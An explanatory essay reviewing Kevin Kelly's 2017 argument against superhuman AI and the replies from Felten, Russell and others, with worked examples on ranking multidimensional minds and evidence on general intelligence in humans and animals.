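# Kevin Kelly's "The Myth of a Superhuman AI" and the Replies to It

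## What does the essay claim, and what was it answering?

In April 2017, the American writer and editor Kevin Kelly published "The Myth of a Superhuman AI", an essay arguing that people who expect machines to surpass human intelligence and then take over rely on five assumptions without evidence. He counters with five claims of his own, which he calls "heresies", and ends by calling superhuman AI a myth. Computer scientists, a neuroscientist and a number of bloggers recommended or rebutted the essay, and replies were still appearing years later.

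Kelly was the founding executive editor of the technology magazine Wired, and Long Now, a foundation that encourages very long-term thinking, lists him as a co-founder. He is enthusiastic about AI, which makes him an unusual sceptic. Backchannel, an online magazine within Wired, published the essay on 25 April 2017 under a longer title that began *The AI Cargo Cult* (2017). Kelly reposted it on his blog, The Technium, two days later.

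### Four terms

A superintelligence is a system that far outperforms humans at nearly all the mental work that matters to them. The philosopher Nick Bostrom did the most to popularize the term. He defines it as an intelligence "much smarter than the best human brains in practically every field", as quoted in Marketing AI Institute's *What Elon Musk, Nick Bostrom and Demis Hassabis Think*. Neither definition requires the system to think like a person or to be infinitely intelligent.

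An intelligence explosion is a series of rapid gains in which AI systems design better AI systems, which then design even better ones. The singularity is the predicted point after which machine-driven progress is too fast for people to foresee. Vernor Vinge, a mathematician and science fiction writer, borrowed the word from the physics of black holes. As Kelly explained in *The Singularity Is Always Near* (The Technium, 2006), no information gets out once an object has passed a certain point, so nobody outside can know what becomes of it.

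The alignment problem is the difficulty of making a capable system pursue what people intend. Some people who expect superintelligence fear it because of this problem, since a machine that is very good at reaching goals is dangerous if the goals are slightly wrong.

One of these ideas can be true without the others. A superintelligence could arrive slowly, after a century of ordinary engineering, without an explosion. An explosion could run for a while and then stall. A misaligned system could do a great deal of harm without being superhuman at everything. Kelly moves between the ideas rather freely, so it helps to ask at each step of his essay which of them he is denying.

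### What Kelly was answering

Kelly opens with the question audiences ask him most often, which is whether AIs will become so much smarter than people that they take all the jobs and resources, and humans go extinct. He attributes some of the audiences' worry to experts, and names Stephen Hawking, Elon Musk, Max Tegmark, Sam Harris and Bill Gates.

Bostrom's 2014 book *Superintelligence* was the standard text on the worry. Harris, an author and podcaster trained in philosophy and neuroscience, brought the worry to a much larger audience in a 2016 TED talk.

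The event that Kelly himself cites is a conference panel. In January 2017 the Future of Life Institute, a think tank concerned with large-scale risks from technology, held a gathering at the Asilomar hotel on the Californian coast. The New York Times' *Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk and the Feud Over Killer Robots* (2018) likened it to a meeting of 1975 in the same small town, where geneticists discussed whether their work would end up harming the world. The programme, which Conn (2017), in *Beneficial AI 2017*, set out in full, had a session on the afternoon of Saturday 7 January under the title "Superintelligence: Science or fiction?" Nine people sat on its main panel:

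- Bostrom and Harris;
- Musk, of Tesla and SpaceX;
- the inventor and futurist Ray Kurzweil, then at Google;
- Demis Hassabis, who co-founded the AI laboratory DeepMind;
- the computer scientists Stuart Russell and Bart Selman;
- the philosopher David Chalmers;
- Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype.

Kelly writes that all nine panelists agreed superhuman intelligence was "inevitable and not far away", which is only half right. Asked whether superintelligence would actually happen, the speakers said yes or something close to it. Marketing AI Institute recorded a "probably" from Bostrom, a joke from Musk, and a caveat from Harris that some catastrophe might prevent it. The Next Web's *Stephen Hawking thinks AI will cure disease if it doesn't kill us* (2017) also counted nine yeses. But the speakers disagreed about how long it would take to get from human-level AI to superintelligence, with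 some expecting years and others days. Those estimates leave open when human-level AI would arrive.

Harris stressed that the date did not matter. Big Think quoted him telling the audience that a wait of 50 or 100 years is reassuring only to someone who already knows how long it takes to build superintelligence safely. If he was right, much of Kelly's essay does not answer him, because it consists of evidence that superintelligence is far off.

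Selman said on the same stage that he expected machines to pass human ability in a number of areas "but not in all at the same time", and called this an uneven process. So at least one of the nine already thought of intelligence as having many parts, as Kelly does, and still said yes to superintelligence.

### The five assumptions and the five claims

Kelly prints his two lists one after the other. Side by side, in slightly shortened form, they look like this.

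| | What believers assume, according to Kelly | What Kelly claims instead |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | AI is already getting smarter than humans, at an exponential rate | Intelligence has more than one dimension, so "smarter than humans" means nothing |
| 2 | People will turn AI into a general-purpose intelligence like their own | Humans do not have general-purpose minds, and AIs will not either |
| 3 | People can make human intelligence in silicon | Cost will limit the emulation of human thinking in other media |
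| 4 | Intelligence can expand without limit | The dimensions of intelligence are not infinite |
| 5 | An exploding superintelligence can solve most human problems | Intelligence is only one factor in progress |

Most of the five entries on the right are compatible with the entries beside them on the left, although the layout suggests that each pair is a contradiction.

The top row is the clearest case, because the assumption is about how fast AI is improving and the claim is about whether intelligence has a single dimension. A mind with forty separate abilities could double its score on every one of them each year, while a mind with only one ability could fail to improve at all. The two questions are linked, since without a single scale of intelligence, "exponentially smarter" doesn't refer to anything measurable. But Kelly doesn't use this to argue against exponential growth. His argument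 comes much later, in the part of the essay on limits, where he reports asking AI experts for signs of exponential gains and getting none. He says there that intelligence is not growing exponentially "no matter how you measure it", which assumes that it can be measured somehow.

Under the first claim, Kelly attacks the picture of intelligence as a ladder, with small animals at the bottom, geniuses near the top and AI about to climb past them. He criticises Bostrom's book for presenting it this way. He says biologists gave up the ladder of evolution, and offers instead a circular family tree by David Hillis of the University of Texas, which places every living species at the rim, including cockroaches and humans. Kelly argues that nobody can rank a parrot, a dolphin, an octopus and a gorilla by intelligence. Squirrels remember where they left several thousand acorns and calculators beat everyone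 at arithmetic, but both are bad at most other things. He predicts that future AIs will think in ways unknown in nature, much as aeroplanes fly without flapping their wings.

Kelly comes closest to outright denial on the assumption about general-purpose minds. He rejects both the claim that human intelligence is general and the claim that AI will become so. He argues that human thinking is a specialised set of abilities that evolved for survival on one planet. A mind that tries to do everything, he says, will be like a Swiss army knife, passable at many jobs and excellent at none, because engineers always have to trade one quality against another.

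Kelly's objection to making human intelligence in silicon concerns cost rather than possibility. To emulate a system is to reproduce its working, step by step, on another system. Computer scientists hold that any general computer can emulate any other, given unlimited memory and time. Kelly accepts this but replies that real computers have neither, so a mind running on very different material will be slower than the original. He then goes further than his heading and says that only something very like living brain tissue will produce very human-like thought. It would then be cheaper, he says, to make a human, which takes nine months. Something can be both possible and expensive, so both entries in the row could be true. Both could also be irrelevant, since a machine might outperform people without thinking like them. Kelly partly concedes this when he calls the alien character of machine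 thinking its chief asset.

Kelly's claim about infinity could mean that there are finitely many dimensions or that each dimension has a limit. His text shows that he means the latter. He argues that temperature, space, time and speed are all finite, so reason presumably is too, and that its limit could be at the human level or just above it. This contradicts "without limit", but it leaves open whether anyone needs that assumption to be worried.

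The same part of the essay lists 26 kinds of mind that might one day exist and be superior to ours in some way. The list fits poorly with the rest of the essay. One entry is a general problem-solving mind that lacks self-awareness, though Kelly has just said that no AI will have a general-purpose mind. Another is a mind that can create a greater mind, which can create a still greater one, and so on. That process is, more or less by definition, an intelligence explosion.

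The disagreement in the last row is about pace. Kelly uses "thinkism" to mean the belief that only a lack of intelligence holds back progress, and he replies that experiments take time however fast the experimenter thinks. He has "no doubt" that a super AI would speed up science, but he denies that the results would be instant. Someone could agree with all of this and still expect such a machine to solve most of our problems eventually.

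Kelly's overall argument also has a gap, apart from those in the individual rows. He reasons that if the expectation of an AI takeover rests on five assumptions with no basis in evidence, it is closer to a religious belief than a scientific one. This works only if the expectation depends on those five in particular. He spends most of the essay arguing that they lack evidence and very little showing that believers need them. Marketing AI Institute drew up a different, shorter list of what the Asilomar panel had taken for granted: that human intelligence is an engineering problem, that processing power has no physical ceiling, and that a machine past a certain threshold could quickly improve itself. Kelly's points about limits and self-improvement apply to that list, but his points about human-like minds and the cost of copying them mostly do not.

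### What he concludes

Kelly's conclusion is milder than his title. He says he could be wrong, since someone might discover a universal measure of intelligence or find that intelligence is infinite in all directions. Because people know so little about the subject, he puts the chance of "some kind of AI singularity" above zero, but he thinks the evidence makes it "highly unlikely". He calls superhuman AI "a remote possible existential threat" and considers it worth some thought. He even agrees with the people he criticises about alignment, and wants engineers to build friendly AIs with values that match ours.

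Kelly objects to letting a remote possibility guide everything else. He says an asteroid strike would also be catastrophic, and he approves of the foundation that watches for asteroids, but he doesn't think anyone should base climate policy or city planning on one. The example is a curious choice because it had already come up in connection with the Asilomar panel to support the opposite point, that a tiny risk can be grave enough to deserve serious preparation. The comparison does little for either side without an estimate of the probability, and Kelly says only that it is "greater than zero".

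Kelly also qualifies his religious language. He calls the idea of a superhuman AI religious "at this moment", which leaves room for it to become scientific. The cargo cults in the original title grew up on Pacific islands during the Second World War, after aircraft had dropped goods there and left. Islanders prayed for the planes to return, and some were still waiting fifty years later. Kelly writes that superhuman AI *could* turn out to be another such cult.

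Even so, Kelly expects hundreds of new kinds of machine mind, most of them unlike ours and many better than ours at particular things. He says AI will have more power to change the world than any earlier invention, and that by the end of the century it will "touch and remake everything in our lives".

If "smarter than humans" is a meaningless phrase, as Kelly says, then the arrival of something smarter than humans can't be likely or unlikely, because only a meaningful statement has a probability. But Kelly also allows that a universal measure of intelligence might turn up. This in effect replaces "meaningless" with the weaker claim that nobody at present has a scale on which to rank minds, and that he doubts anybody will find one. That position is easier to defend, and it is probably the fairest way to read him.

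### What he had said before

Kelly had been writing about these questions for more than ten years, and he had not always found the phrase meaningless. He was already making the religious charge in his 2006 essay, where he compared the singularity to the Rapture, the moment when some Christians expect to rise bodily into heaven. He also doubted that humans are clever enough to start a chain of ever-greater minds. But he made that point by saying that a chimp is "hundreds of times smarter than an ant", which ranks both animals on the single scale of intelligence he would later call a myth.

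In 2006, Kelly mainly criticized the mathematics behind the singularity. He argued that an exponential curve seems to shoot upwards wherever one stops drawing it, so someone plotting progress in 1800 would also have found a singularity just ahead. Kurzweil (2006), whose book *The Singularity Is Near* Kelly was criticizing, replied on 3 May of that year in *Response to 'The Singularity Is Always Near'*. He agreed that the growth is smooth and that the singularity is not a discrete event, but denied that this made it harmless. He noted that when the early internet doubled from 10,000 machines to 20,000, only a few thousand scientists cared, but when it doubled from 10 million to 20 million, the consequences were far larger even though the curve looked identical. He also said that the singularity had nothing to do with infinity, and that the metaphor referred to the boundary of a black hole,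 past which it is hard to see. Kelly still wrote in 2017 that believers assume an infinite scale of intelligence, although Kurzweil, the best-known of them, had rejected infinity in his reply to Kelly eleven years earlier.

The 2017 essay contrasts most sharply with *Thinkism*, a September 2008 post on Kelly's blog, The Technium. In that post, Kelly said that nothing in the universe or in our minds appears to prevent people from making a machine as smart as themselves, and probably, though less surely, a smarter one. He thought it very possible that this would happen by 2045 or long before, and he bet on Google to do it, but he doubted that much would change the next day. The 2017 essay leaves out the opening concession that such machines appear possible but keeps the doubt about their effects. It repeats whole sentences on cancer, ageing and particle colliders almost unchanged, under the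 claim that intelligence is only one factor in progress.

A few months later, the website Edge asked a group of thinkers its annual question, which was what would change everything. In *A New Kind of Mind*, Kelly (2009) answered that it would be cheap AI that learns and improves itself. He added that this AI need not be superhuman, or even human-like, and that its greatest benefit would come from thinking differently from humans. His 2017 essay takes a similar view. But he also described the intelligence of the web as "self-accelerating", growing with every click, an idea he was much more sceptical of in 2017. In another early post on The Technium, which sketched a taxonomy of minds, he expected many manufactured minds to be general intelligences, "some superior to our mind in many ways".

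Kelly had mostly reached his new position by 2015. *Call Them Artificial Aliens* (Kelly, 2015), his answer to another Edge question, describes human intelligence as a society of intelligences in a small corner of the space of possible minds, and puts "general purpose" in quotation marks. He doubted instant progress almost as much as he had in 2008, but he had become less willing to say that a machine could be smarter than a person. The 2017 essay does not mention this change.

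### Who endorsed it and who answered it

Other technologists also wrote skeptically about superhuman AI. The programmer Maciej Cegłowski had mocked the subject in an October 2016 talk, which he published as Idle Words' *Superintelligence* (2016). François Chollet, who created a widely used deep learning library, argued in late 2017 that an intelligence explosion is impossible. MIRI, a research institute that studies the risks of advanced AI, published a rebuttal, *A reply to Francois Chollet on intelligence explosion* (2017). The people and publications below dealt with Kelly directly.

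Endorsements and recommendations:

- 27 April 2017: Boing Boing's *Kevin Kelly*, an approving notice on a popular group blog.
- 5 May 2017: *A good read on superhuman artificial intelligence* (2017), a blog post in "complete agreement with all main points".
- Undated: Long Now, Kelly's own foundation, which recommended a "widely-shared essay".
- Undated: a blogger at The New Atlantis, no great fan of Kelly's futurism, who praised his attack on treating intelligence as one thing.
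- 2021 or later, in its current version: the neuroscientist Erik Hoel, who called the essay "particularly good" in The Intrinsic Perspective and extended its argument.

Replies:

- By January 2013: Michael Anissimov, a writer on futurism, whose *Think Twice* answered the 2008 post on thinkism.
- 2017, while the essay was still recent: Edward Felten, a Princeton computer scientist, who argued in CITP's *Multiple Intelligences, and Superintelligence* that all five claims could be true and superintelligence could still exist.
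- Undated: Harris, who discussed the same issues with Kelly on his podcast.
- 2019: Russell, who took up the claim that "smarter than humans" is meaningless in his book *Human Compatible*.
- Undated: *There are no free lunches, but organic lunches are super expensive*, a reply to Kelly and Hoel together, on why the limits of evolved brains need not bind machines.

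## If intelligence has many dimensions, can one mind still be smarter than another?

Kelly's first claim is that intelligence consists of many separate abilities, and that "smarter than humans" is therefore a meaningless phrase. Most of the replies accept the premise, or at least don't dispute it, but attack the conclusion.

### Kelly's case for many dimensions

Kelly rejects the idea that intelligence is a single scale, which he compares to loudness. Small animals are at the quiet end, geniuses are much louder, and a superintelligence is louder still. On such a scale, it is easy to imagine intelligence rising past the human level. His circular family tree of species, by contrast, has no top. Every species on its rim comes from three billion years of unbroken reproduction, so bacteria are as highly evolved as humans.

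The tree is weak evidence about minds. It shows that all living species have been evolving for equally long, but that doesn't make them equal in any particular trait. Blue whales and clams are both on the rim, for example, but blue whales are heavier.

Kelly's animal examples are better evidence. He names eight animals, from the parrot to the gorilla, and says that science has no way to rank them by intelligence. All eight might have the same general intelligence, he concedes, but nobody has a single metric that could show it. Zoologists instead have many metrics for many kinds of thinking. He describes the human mind as a bundle too, made up of deduction, induction, spatial logic, emotional intelligence, two kinds of memory and other abilities, and less lopsided than the squirrel's or the calculator's. The premise that intelligence has many dimensions is at least plausible, though how separate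 human abilities are is partly a question for test data.

Kelly concludes that when a machine solves problems that people couldn't, they will want to call it smarter, "but really it is different than us". Yet a thing can be both different and better. The aeroplane, his own example of an alien way of flying, is also faster than any bird. Kelly also argues that the complexity of a mind is "hard to measure scientifically at the moment", and that nobody can even say whether a cucumber is more complex than a Boeing 747. But one mind could be more complex than another even if we lack a way to measure complexity, just as some things were hotter than others before anyone had a thermometer.

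### Ranking minds without a single scale

One mind dominates another if it is at least as good on every dimension and better on at least one. We can apply this definition without deciding how much memory matters compared with maths. The scores below are invented, on a scale from 0 to 10.

| | Memory | Maths | Language | Planning | Against the human |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 | |
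| Calculator | 9 | 10 | 0 | 0 | Neither dominates |
| System A | 6 | 9 | 7 | 6 | Dominates |
| System B | 4 | 9 | 9 | 9 | Neither dominates |

The calculator wins on two abilities and loses on two. System A wins on all four. System B wins on three by a wide margin, but its narrow loss on memory prevents dominance.

Mathematicians call this kind of relation a partial ordering. It ranks some pairs but not others, and if Ann dominates Bob and Bob dominates Carl, then Ann dominates Carl. A total ordering, such as height, ranks every pair. When Kelly asks for eight animals in a line, he is asking for a total ordering. Its absence shows that some pairs have no ranking, but his conclusion needs the much stronger claim that no pair has one.

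Dominance is a demanding standard, and people often compare things that fail it. To rank System B against the human, someone has to weight the abilities. Suppose memory gets a share *w* of the total weight and the other three abilities divide the rest. The human averages 5 whatever the weights are. System B averages

4*w* + 9(1 − *w*) = 9 − 5*w*,

which is more than 5 as long as *w* is below 0.8. So System B has the higher average unless memory gets at least 80% of the weight, and the human has it only if memory gets more than that. Anyone who insisted that the human was smarter would have to treat memory as more than four times as important as everything else put together.

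The case for the calculator is much weaker than the case for System A, which wins under every possible weighting. With equal weights, the calculator averages 4.75 and loses to the human. If memory and maths each go from 25% to 27%, and language and planning each drop to 23%, it averages 5.13 and wins. A result that changes when each weight moves by two percentage points is weak evidence that either is smarter.

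The 80% figure depends on comparing points on one scale with points on another, and nobody knows whether a point of memory is worth a point of planning. Dominance uses only the order of minds on each scale, which stays the same if the scale is stretched or squeezed, so it doesn't need the universal metric that Kelly says someone might yet discover.

Many ordinary comparisons combine several dimensions. D'Ambrosio and Hedden, in *Multidimensional Adjectives*, use "healthier" as their main example. They imagine Bill, who has excellent muscles and bones but a mediocre heart, and compare him with a long series of possible Suzys. Every Suzy has somewhat worse muscles and bones than Bill, but their hearts improve in tiny steps from worse than his to much better. The first Suzy is less healthy than Bill and the last is at least as healthy, but nobody can say where the change happens. Some philosophers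 hold that in the middle of the series, neither person is at least as healthy as the other. D'Ambrosio and Hedden lean towards saying that one of them is, but that it is indeterminate which. On either view, the comparison is clear at the ends of the series, and "smarter" can be vague in the same way without being meaningless.

The people Kelly was criticising had defined superintelligence as something close to dominance. The mathematician I. J. Good wrote in 1965 of a machine that could "far surpass all the intellectual activities of any man however clever". Bostrom's book defines it as greatly superior performance in "virtually all domains of interest", and the word "virtually" allows for something like System B. Chilson and Schwitzgebel (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence as Strange Intelligence*, quote both definitions, along with Bostrom's remark that calculators already beat us at arithmetic,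 so Kelly's calculator example would not have surprised him. But they also find passages that fit Kelly's description, where Bostrom writes as if AI were moving along a line from below the human level to parity and then far beyond all of humanity combined.

The same two situations appear in published ability scores for real systems. *A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025) scored models on ten abilities worth 10 points each, with a total of 100 representing a well-educated adult. OpenAI's GPT-5 scored 57 and the earlier GPT-4 scored 27. GPT-5 was ahead on seven abilities and level on the other three, so it dominates GPT-4 on this list, and we can compare the two without weighting the abilities.

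An overall score for GPT-5 is much harder to defend. It got full marks for maths and for reading and writing, but zero for storing new long-term memories. Reynolds (2025), in *From Checklists to Clusters*, objects to equal weights, doubting that a system that cannot retain new information is generally intelligent. *A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI* (2025) rescores the same results with geometric means, which multiply ability scores instead of adding them, so one very low score drags down the total. Its formula includes a tiny constant because a single zero would otherwise make the total zero. Newer models have since scored higher, but the choice of formula is still unsettled.

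Chilson and Schwitzgebel consider this the central difficulty. They argue that if one model of intelligence gives a system a score of 3.56, another, about equally plausible model will always give a very different number. That is a good reason to distrust any single figure for intelligence, but every formula that rewards ability will still rank GPT-5 above GPT-4.

### Felten's centre fielder

Felten's reply on the CITP blog relies on dominance, which means being better on every dimension. He says he has no informed opinion on whether human intelligence is one thing or several, and he leaves open whether machine intelligence will always be a bundle of separate skills, but he calls Kelly's conclusion "not correct". His example is a centre fielder in baseball, who has to run, throw, tell balls from strikes, hit accurately and hit with power. Every major-league centre fielder is far better than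 Felten at each of these, and so is better at playing centre field, even though the job has many dimensions.

Felten's baseball example refutes "meaningless", since one clear case is enough. But it is an easy case, because he compares professionals with himself. Between two professionals, often neither dominates, because one hits better and the other runs faster. A manager who has to choose between them can weigh each skill by how much it helps the team win, but there is no agreed equivalent of winning for weighing the dimensions of intelligence.

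The first reader to comment on Felten's post made a related objection. The reader said we pretty much know the component skills of playing centre field, but asked whether we have "as good a grip on intelligence". The reader also wondered whether we are using two different notions of intelligence if human and machine minds work differently. A fairly good answer to that worry is that Felten compares results, such as whether a throw from centre field reaches home plate, regardless of who or what threw it.

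The missing list of components is a more serious problem. Without a full list of mental abilities, nobody can be certain that one mind dominates another. The claim would still be meaningful, just as "this is the oldest tree in the forest" is meaningful to people who haven't counted the rings. So Felten's logic still holds, but the missing list makes it harder to apply.

### Russell's chimpanzee

Kelly could accept everything Felten says and reply that real machines will look more like System B than System A. Russell answers that reply in *Many Experts Say We Shouldn’t Worry About Superintelligent AI. They’re Wrong*, an article based on his 2019 book. He grants that intelligence has many facets, and says that comparing the intelligence of AlphaGo, the champion Go-playing program, with that of Google's search engine is "quite meaningless". Like Felten, he first answers Kelly by saying that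 a machine could exceed humans in all relevant dimensions. But he considers this a rather strong assumption, and an unnecessary one for his argument.

Russell points out that chimpanzees probably have better short-term memory than humans, even on tasks designed for humans, such as recalling sequences of digits. Humans therefore don't surpass them in every dimension of intelligence. By Kelly's reasoning, this means humans are not smarter than chimpanzees, and "smarter than a chimpanzee" is a meaningless concept. Russell calls this "cold comfort" to the chimpanzees, who survive only because humans allow it.

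If the chimpanzee in the worked example scores 6 for memory and 1 for everything else, the human is one point behind on memory and four points ahead on the other three abilities. System B compares with the human in exactly the same way. Anyone willing to say that humans are smarter than chimpanzees should therefore be willing to say that System B is smarter than humans, by the same margin and with the same weights.

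Russell argues that Kelly's reasoning proves too much, because if it worked, it would also rule out comparisons that everybody makes and understands. *There are no free lunches, but organic lunches are super expensive*, a reply to Kelly and Hoel, makes the same objection using humans and squirrels as the example. Slate Star Codex's *Book Review* praised Russell's skill at this kind of argument and regretted only that he hadn't cited a certain joke paper.

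*On the Impossibility of Supersized Machines* (Garfinkel, Brundage and colleagues, 2017) is a joke paper dated 1 April, a little over three weeks before Kelly's essay came out. Max Tegmark, one of the worried experts Kelly names, was a co-author. The paper gives seven mock proofs that no machine can ever be larger than a human. In one, "human-level largeness" is meaningless because it could mean matching a person's height, volume, weight, or perhaps the logarithm of girth multiplied by the square of height. Since there are infinitely many metrics, the proof goes, any future machine will surely be larger than humans on some and smaller on others. According to a footnote, some existing systems, such as lamp posts, do exceed humans in narrow dimensions.

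The parody is funny because a lorry is taller, heavier and more voluminous than a person, and so larger on any sensible measure. It refutes the claim that such comparisons are "meaningless" about as thoroughly as Felten does, but it can't show whether future AI will exceed people on every dimension, as a lorry does, or only on some, as a lamp post does.

Humans control the fate of chimpanzees for many reasons, including language, numbers, tools and thousands of years of accumulated knowledge, and Russell's example doesn't show which of these a machine would need to control ours. It does show that one species can control another's fate even if the other is better at some mental tasks. Kelly could agree that humans are not smarter than chimpanzees, only different, but that would not make the chimpanzees any safer.

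### How many abilities matter?

Kelly writes that intelligence may have hundreds of dimensions, and the number greatly affects how likely one mind is to beat another on all of them. Suppose a machine has an independent 90% chance of beating people on each ability. With ten abilities, its chance of winning on all of them is about 35%. With a thousand, it is practically zero. The chance is higher if abilities tend to improve together, but a longer list still gives humans more opportunities to win on at least one.

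Harris, talking with Kelly on his podcast, suggested that perhaps ten abilities, not a thousand, built civilisation. Humans didn't need a squirrel's memory for acorns to get where they are, and a machine wouldn't need it to overtake them. This argument accepts Kelly's premise that intelligence has more than one dimension, and it doesn't directly address whether "smarter" has a meaning, but it makes dominance over humans look achievable. *There are no free lunches* also shortens the list of abilities, by counting only those that help an agent predict and influence the world, though it acknowledges that nobody knows very well which ones do.

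Both versions choose abilities for their relevance to a purpose, such as building civilisation or getting things done, and someone with another purpose would choose other abilities. Chilson and Schwitzgebel think any such list is bound to favour whatever humans are good at, and point out that humans can't detect electrical fields in water or communicate with dolphins by echolocation. This bias does little harm when the question is whether a machine is smarter than humans. A machine can't do worse than humans on abilities they lack altogether, so a human-centred list still includes every ability on which people could be ahead.

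Two research groups have since drawn up lists of ten mental abilities each. One is the list that Hendrycks and colleagues used for their scores. The other is in *Measuring Progress Toward AGI*, by Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues at Google DeepMind (2026). They propose giving the same tasks to AI systems and to a representative sample of adults who have finished secondary school, then recording what share of the people each system beats on each ability. One of their hypothetical systems scores above the best person in the sample on all ten. Their proposal makes dominance testable, and it goes a good way towards answering the reader who told Felten that intelligence has no known components.

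This only partly solves the problem. The two lists of ten differ. Hendrycks and colleagues include speed, for instance, while Burnell and colleagues leave it out because it depends partly on hardware. Burnell and colleagues also say that good tests are scarce for learning, attention, social cognition and metacognition (the ability to monitor one's own thinking). Each faculty also covers several abilities. A memory score has to combine several kinds of remembering, which again requires an awkward choice of weights. A system could lead on all ten faculties and still do worse than people at some narrower skill.

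### Will any one machine do everything better?

Kelly predicts that artificial minds will exceed us in many dimensions, "but no one entity will do all we do ...". This prediction makes sense only if it is meaningful to say that one mind is better than another at everything, so Kelly relies on a comparison of the kind he calls meaningless. But his critics haven't refuted the prediction. Felten's and Russell's arguments show only that a machine better than us at everything we do is conceivable, and give no reason to think that anyone will build one.

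Besides engineering trade-offs, Kelly cites the industrial revolution as evidence. He points out that after 200 years, machines as a class can outrun, outlift and outcut any person, yet no single machine beats an average human at everything. This is fair, but for most of that time hardly anyone was trying to build a machine that did everything, whereas several of the largest AI companies are now trying to build one.

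So far the prediction has held up. *Using profiles of cognitive capability to assess AI suitability for workplace tasks* (2026) estimated eight abilities for some recent AI systems. Factual memory, language and social cognition were among their strongest, and planning, instrumental reasoning and object permanence (knowing that things still exist when out of sight) were among their weakest. The systems differed much more in overall level than in the shape of their profiles. Felten had expected people and machines each to keep some advantages for quite a while, with machines pulling ahead gradually, in one dimension after another. Chilson and Schwitzgebel side with Kelly and expect humans to keep some strengths for as long as the two kinds of mind are built differently.

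The phrase "one entity" is hard to define because an AI system can include other programs. A language model that can use a calculator gets a perfect score in arithmetic, and Burnell and colleagues recommend testing a system together with its built-in tools. Engineers could close a single system's gaps one at a time by adding specialised programs to it. Because people can use calculators too, the same proposal gives the human volunteers access to the same external tools.

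People also work in teams. In *Organizing Intelligence*, Imas, Koh and Legg (2026) model an economy in which coders score 9 for coding and 1 for writing, and writers score the reverse. A worker's overall competence is the harmonic mean of the two scores, which a low score pulls down sharply, so each worker's competence is only 1.8. An equal mix of coders and writers averages 5 on both skills and has a competence of 5. An AI that scored 4 on both would be more than twice as competent as any one worker but less competent than the team. Imas and colleagues reserve the term superintelligence for a system that beats every human at both tasks and at coordinating with others. They say current AI is still fairly bad at coordination. No human team could match the skills of a superintelligence, because a team's average on a skill is never higher than its best member's score.

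## Do tests find one general ability or many separate ones?

Kelly says that science has many metrics for many kinds of thinking but "no single metric" for intelligence. Test scores bear on whether he is right, because people who do well on one test should tend to do well on the others if something general contributes to all of them, while a high score on one should predict little about the others if mental abilities are separate.

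### People

In 1904 the British psychologist Charles Spearman noticed that people who do well on one mental test tend to do well on others, even when the tests look unrelated. Procopio, Keser and colleagues (2025), in *The Genetic Specificity of Cognitive Tests After Controlling for General Cognitive Ability*, call this one of the most consistently replicated findings in psychology. Spearman attributed the pattern to a general factor, which psychologists call *g*.

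To calculate *g*, a researcher gives many people a set of tests and finds the weighted average of their scores that captures the most variance, or differences between people. This average usually captures about 40% of the variance, according to *The evolution of general intelligence* (Burkart, Schubiger and van Schaik, 2017). The rest is specific to clusters of related tests or to single tests.

That percentage depends on how many tests there are as well as on how closely they agree. If every pair among *k* tests has the same correlation *r*, the best weighted average captures a share of

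(1 + (*k* − 1)*r*) / *k*.

If ten tests all correlate with each other at 0.33, their first principal component explains about 40% of the total variance. A correlation of 0.33 is modest, since one score then accounts for only about a tenth of the variance in another. With ten uncorrelated tests, the figure would still be 10%.

Most psychologists now accept a hierarchy of abilities, based largely on John Carroll's 1993 survey of more than 460 data sets. It has *g* at the top, broad abilities such as reasoning about unfamiliar problems in the middle, and narrow skills at the bottom. The human modes of thinking that Kelly lists, such as spatial logic and short-term memory, fit on the lower levels. But Burkart and colleagues report that *g* predicts school results, job performance and even survival better than specific abilities do on their own, so it serves as a rough single metric for people.

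None of this shows that the brain contains a single general ability. Krakauer (2026), in *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI*, distinguishes statistical *g*, a fact about test scores, from psychological *g*, which would be a real capacity that explains them. The psychologist Godfrey Thomson argued in 1916 that the first could exist without the second. Suppose a mind has 100 small, independent abilities and each test draws on a random 40 of them. Two tests will share 16 on average, which gives them a correlation of 16/40, or 0.4. Ten such tests would produce a general factor with 46% of the variance, which is ordinary for human tests, even though the example includes no general ability.

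According to a more recent theory, mutualism, mental processes start out independent in childhood and then help one another develop. For example, a bigger vocabulary makes reading easier, and reading builds vocabulary. Other psychologists think the correlations have a real common cause, such as processing speed or a particular network in the brain. The correlations can't show which theory is right, because all of these theories predict them.

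### Animals

Kelly's main evidence against a single metric of intelligence is that nobody can rank the eight animals. Burkart and colleagues published their review of general intelligence in animals in the same year as his essay.

The best evidence within a single species comes from mice. Researchers have tested them on as many as eight tasks, such as learning a maze or telling smells apart, and the general factor typically accounts for 30% to 40% of the variance. Mice that score high on it are also better at working out what a new item means by ruling out the familiar ones. To check whether high scorers were simply fitter or calmer, one team compared the factor with 21 other measures in 43 mice, including running speed, balance and signs of fear. None of these explained it, although the high scorers did explore more.

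The results for chimpanzees conflict. One team gave much the same tasks to 106 chimpanzees and 105 two-year-old children, and found no clear general factor in either group. Another team gave 13 similar tasks to 99 chimpanzees and did find one. The first team's failure to find a clear factor in the children is a reason to be careful about its result for the chimpanzees.

Comparisons between species bear more directly on Kelly's challenge. In 2006 Deaner and colleagues combined results from nine kinds of experiment on 24 groups of primates. A single factor correctly predicted 85% of the rankings, and the great apes ranked highest. Reader and colleagues later analyzed reports of tool use, innovation, social learning, deception and the extraction of hidden food in 62 primate species, and found that one factor accounted for 65% of the variance. Primates with larger brains scored higher on both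 factors.

When Kelly wrote that there was no scientific evidence of a line, some evidence for one in primates had existed for about ten years. But the gorilla is the only primate on his list, and Burkart and colleagues cite no study that gave a parrot, an octopus and a blue whale the same tests. Even among primates, the line does not always appear. When researchers pooled the scores of 99 animals from seven species on 17 tasks, most of the variance came from the species and the type of task, and they found no sign of a general factor. Burkart and colleagues tentatively suggest that this was because individual scores are noisy and the species were too similar in general ability.

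The review's critics mostly object to inferring an ability from a statistical factor. Shuker, Barrett and colleagues (2017), in *General intelligence does not help us understand cognitive evolution*, call general intelligence "a statistical abstraction, not a cognitive trait". Arden and Zietsch (2017) make the same objection in their title, *An all-positive correlation matrix is not evidence of domain-general intelligence*, and are also uneasy about ranking species. Andrew Buskell and Marta Halina, in a commentary printed with the review, point out that flexible behaviour does not go along with problem-solving ability or brain size in grackles and New Caledonian crows, though all three are supposed to be marks of general intelligence.

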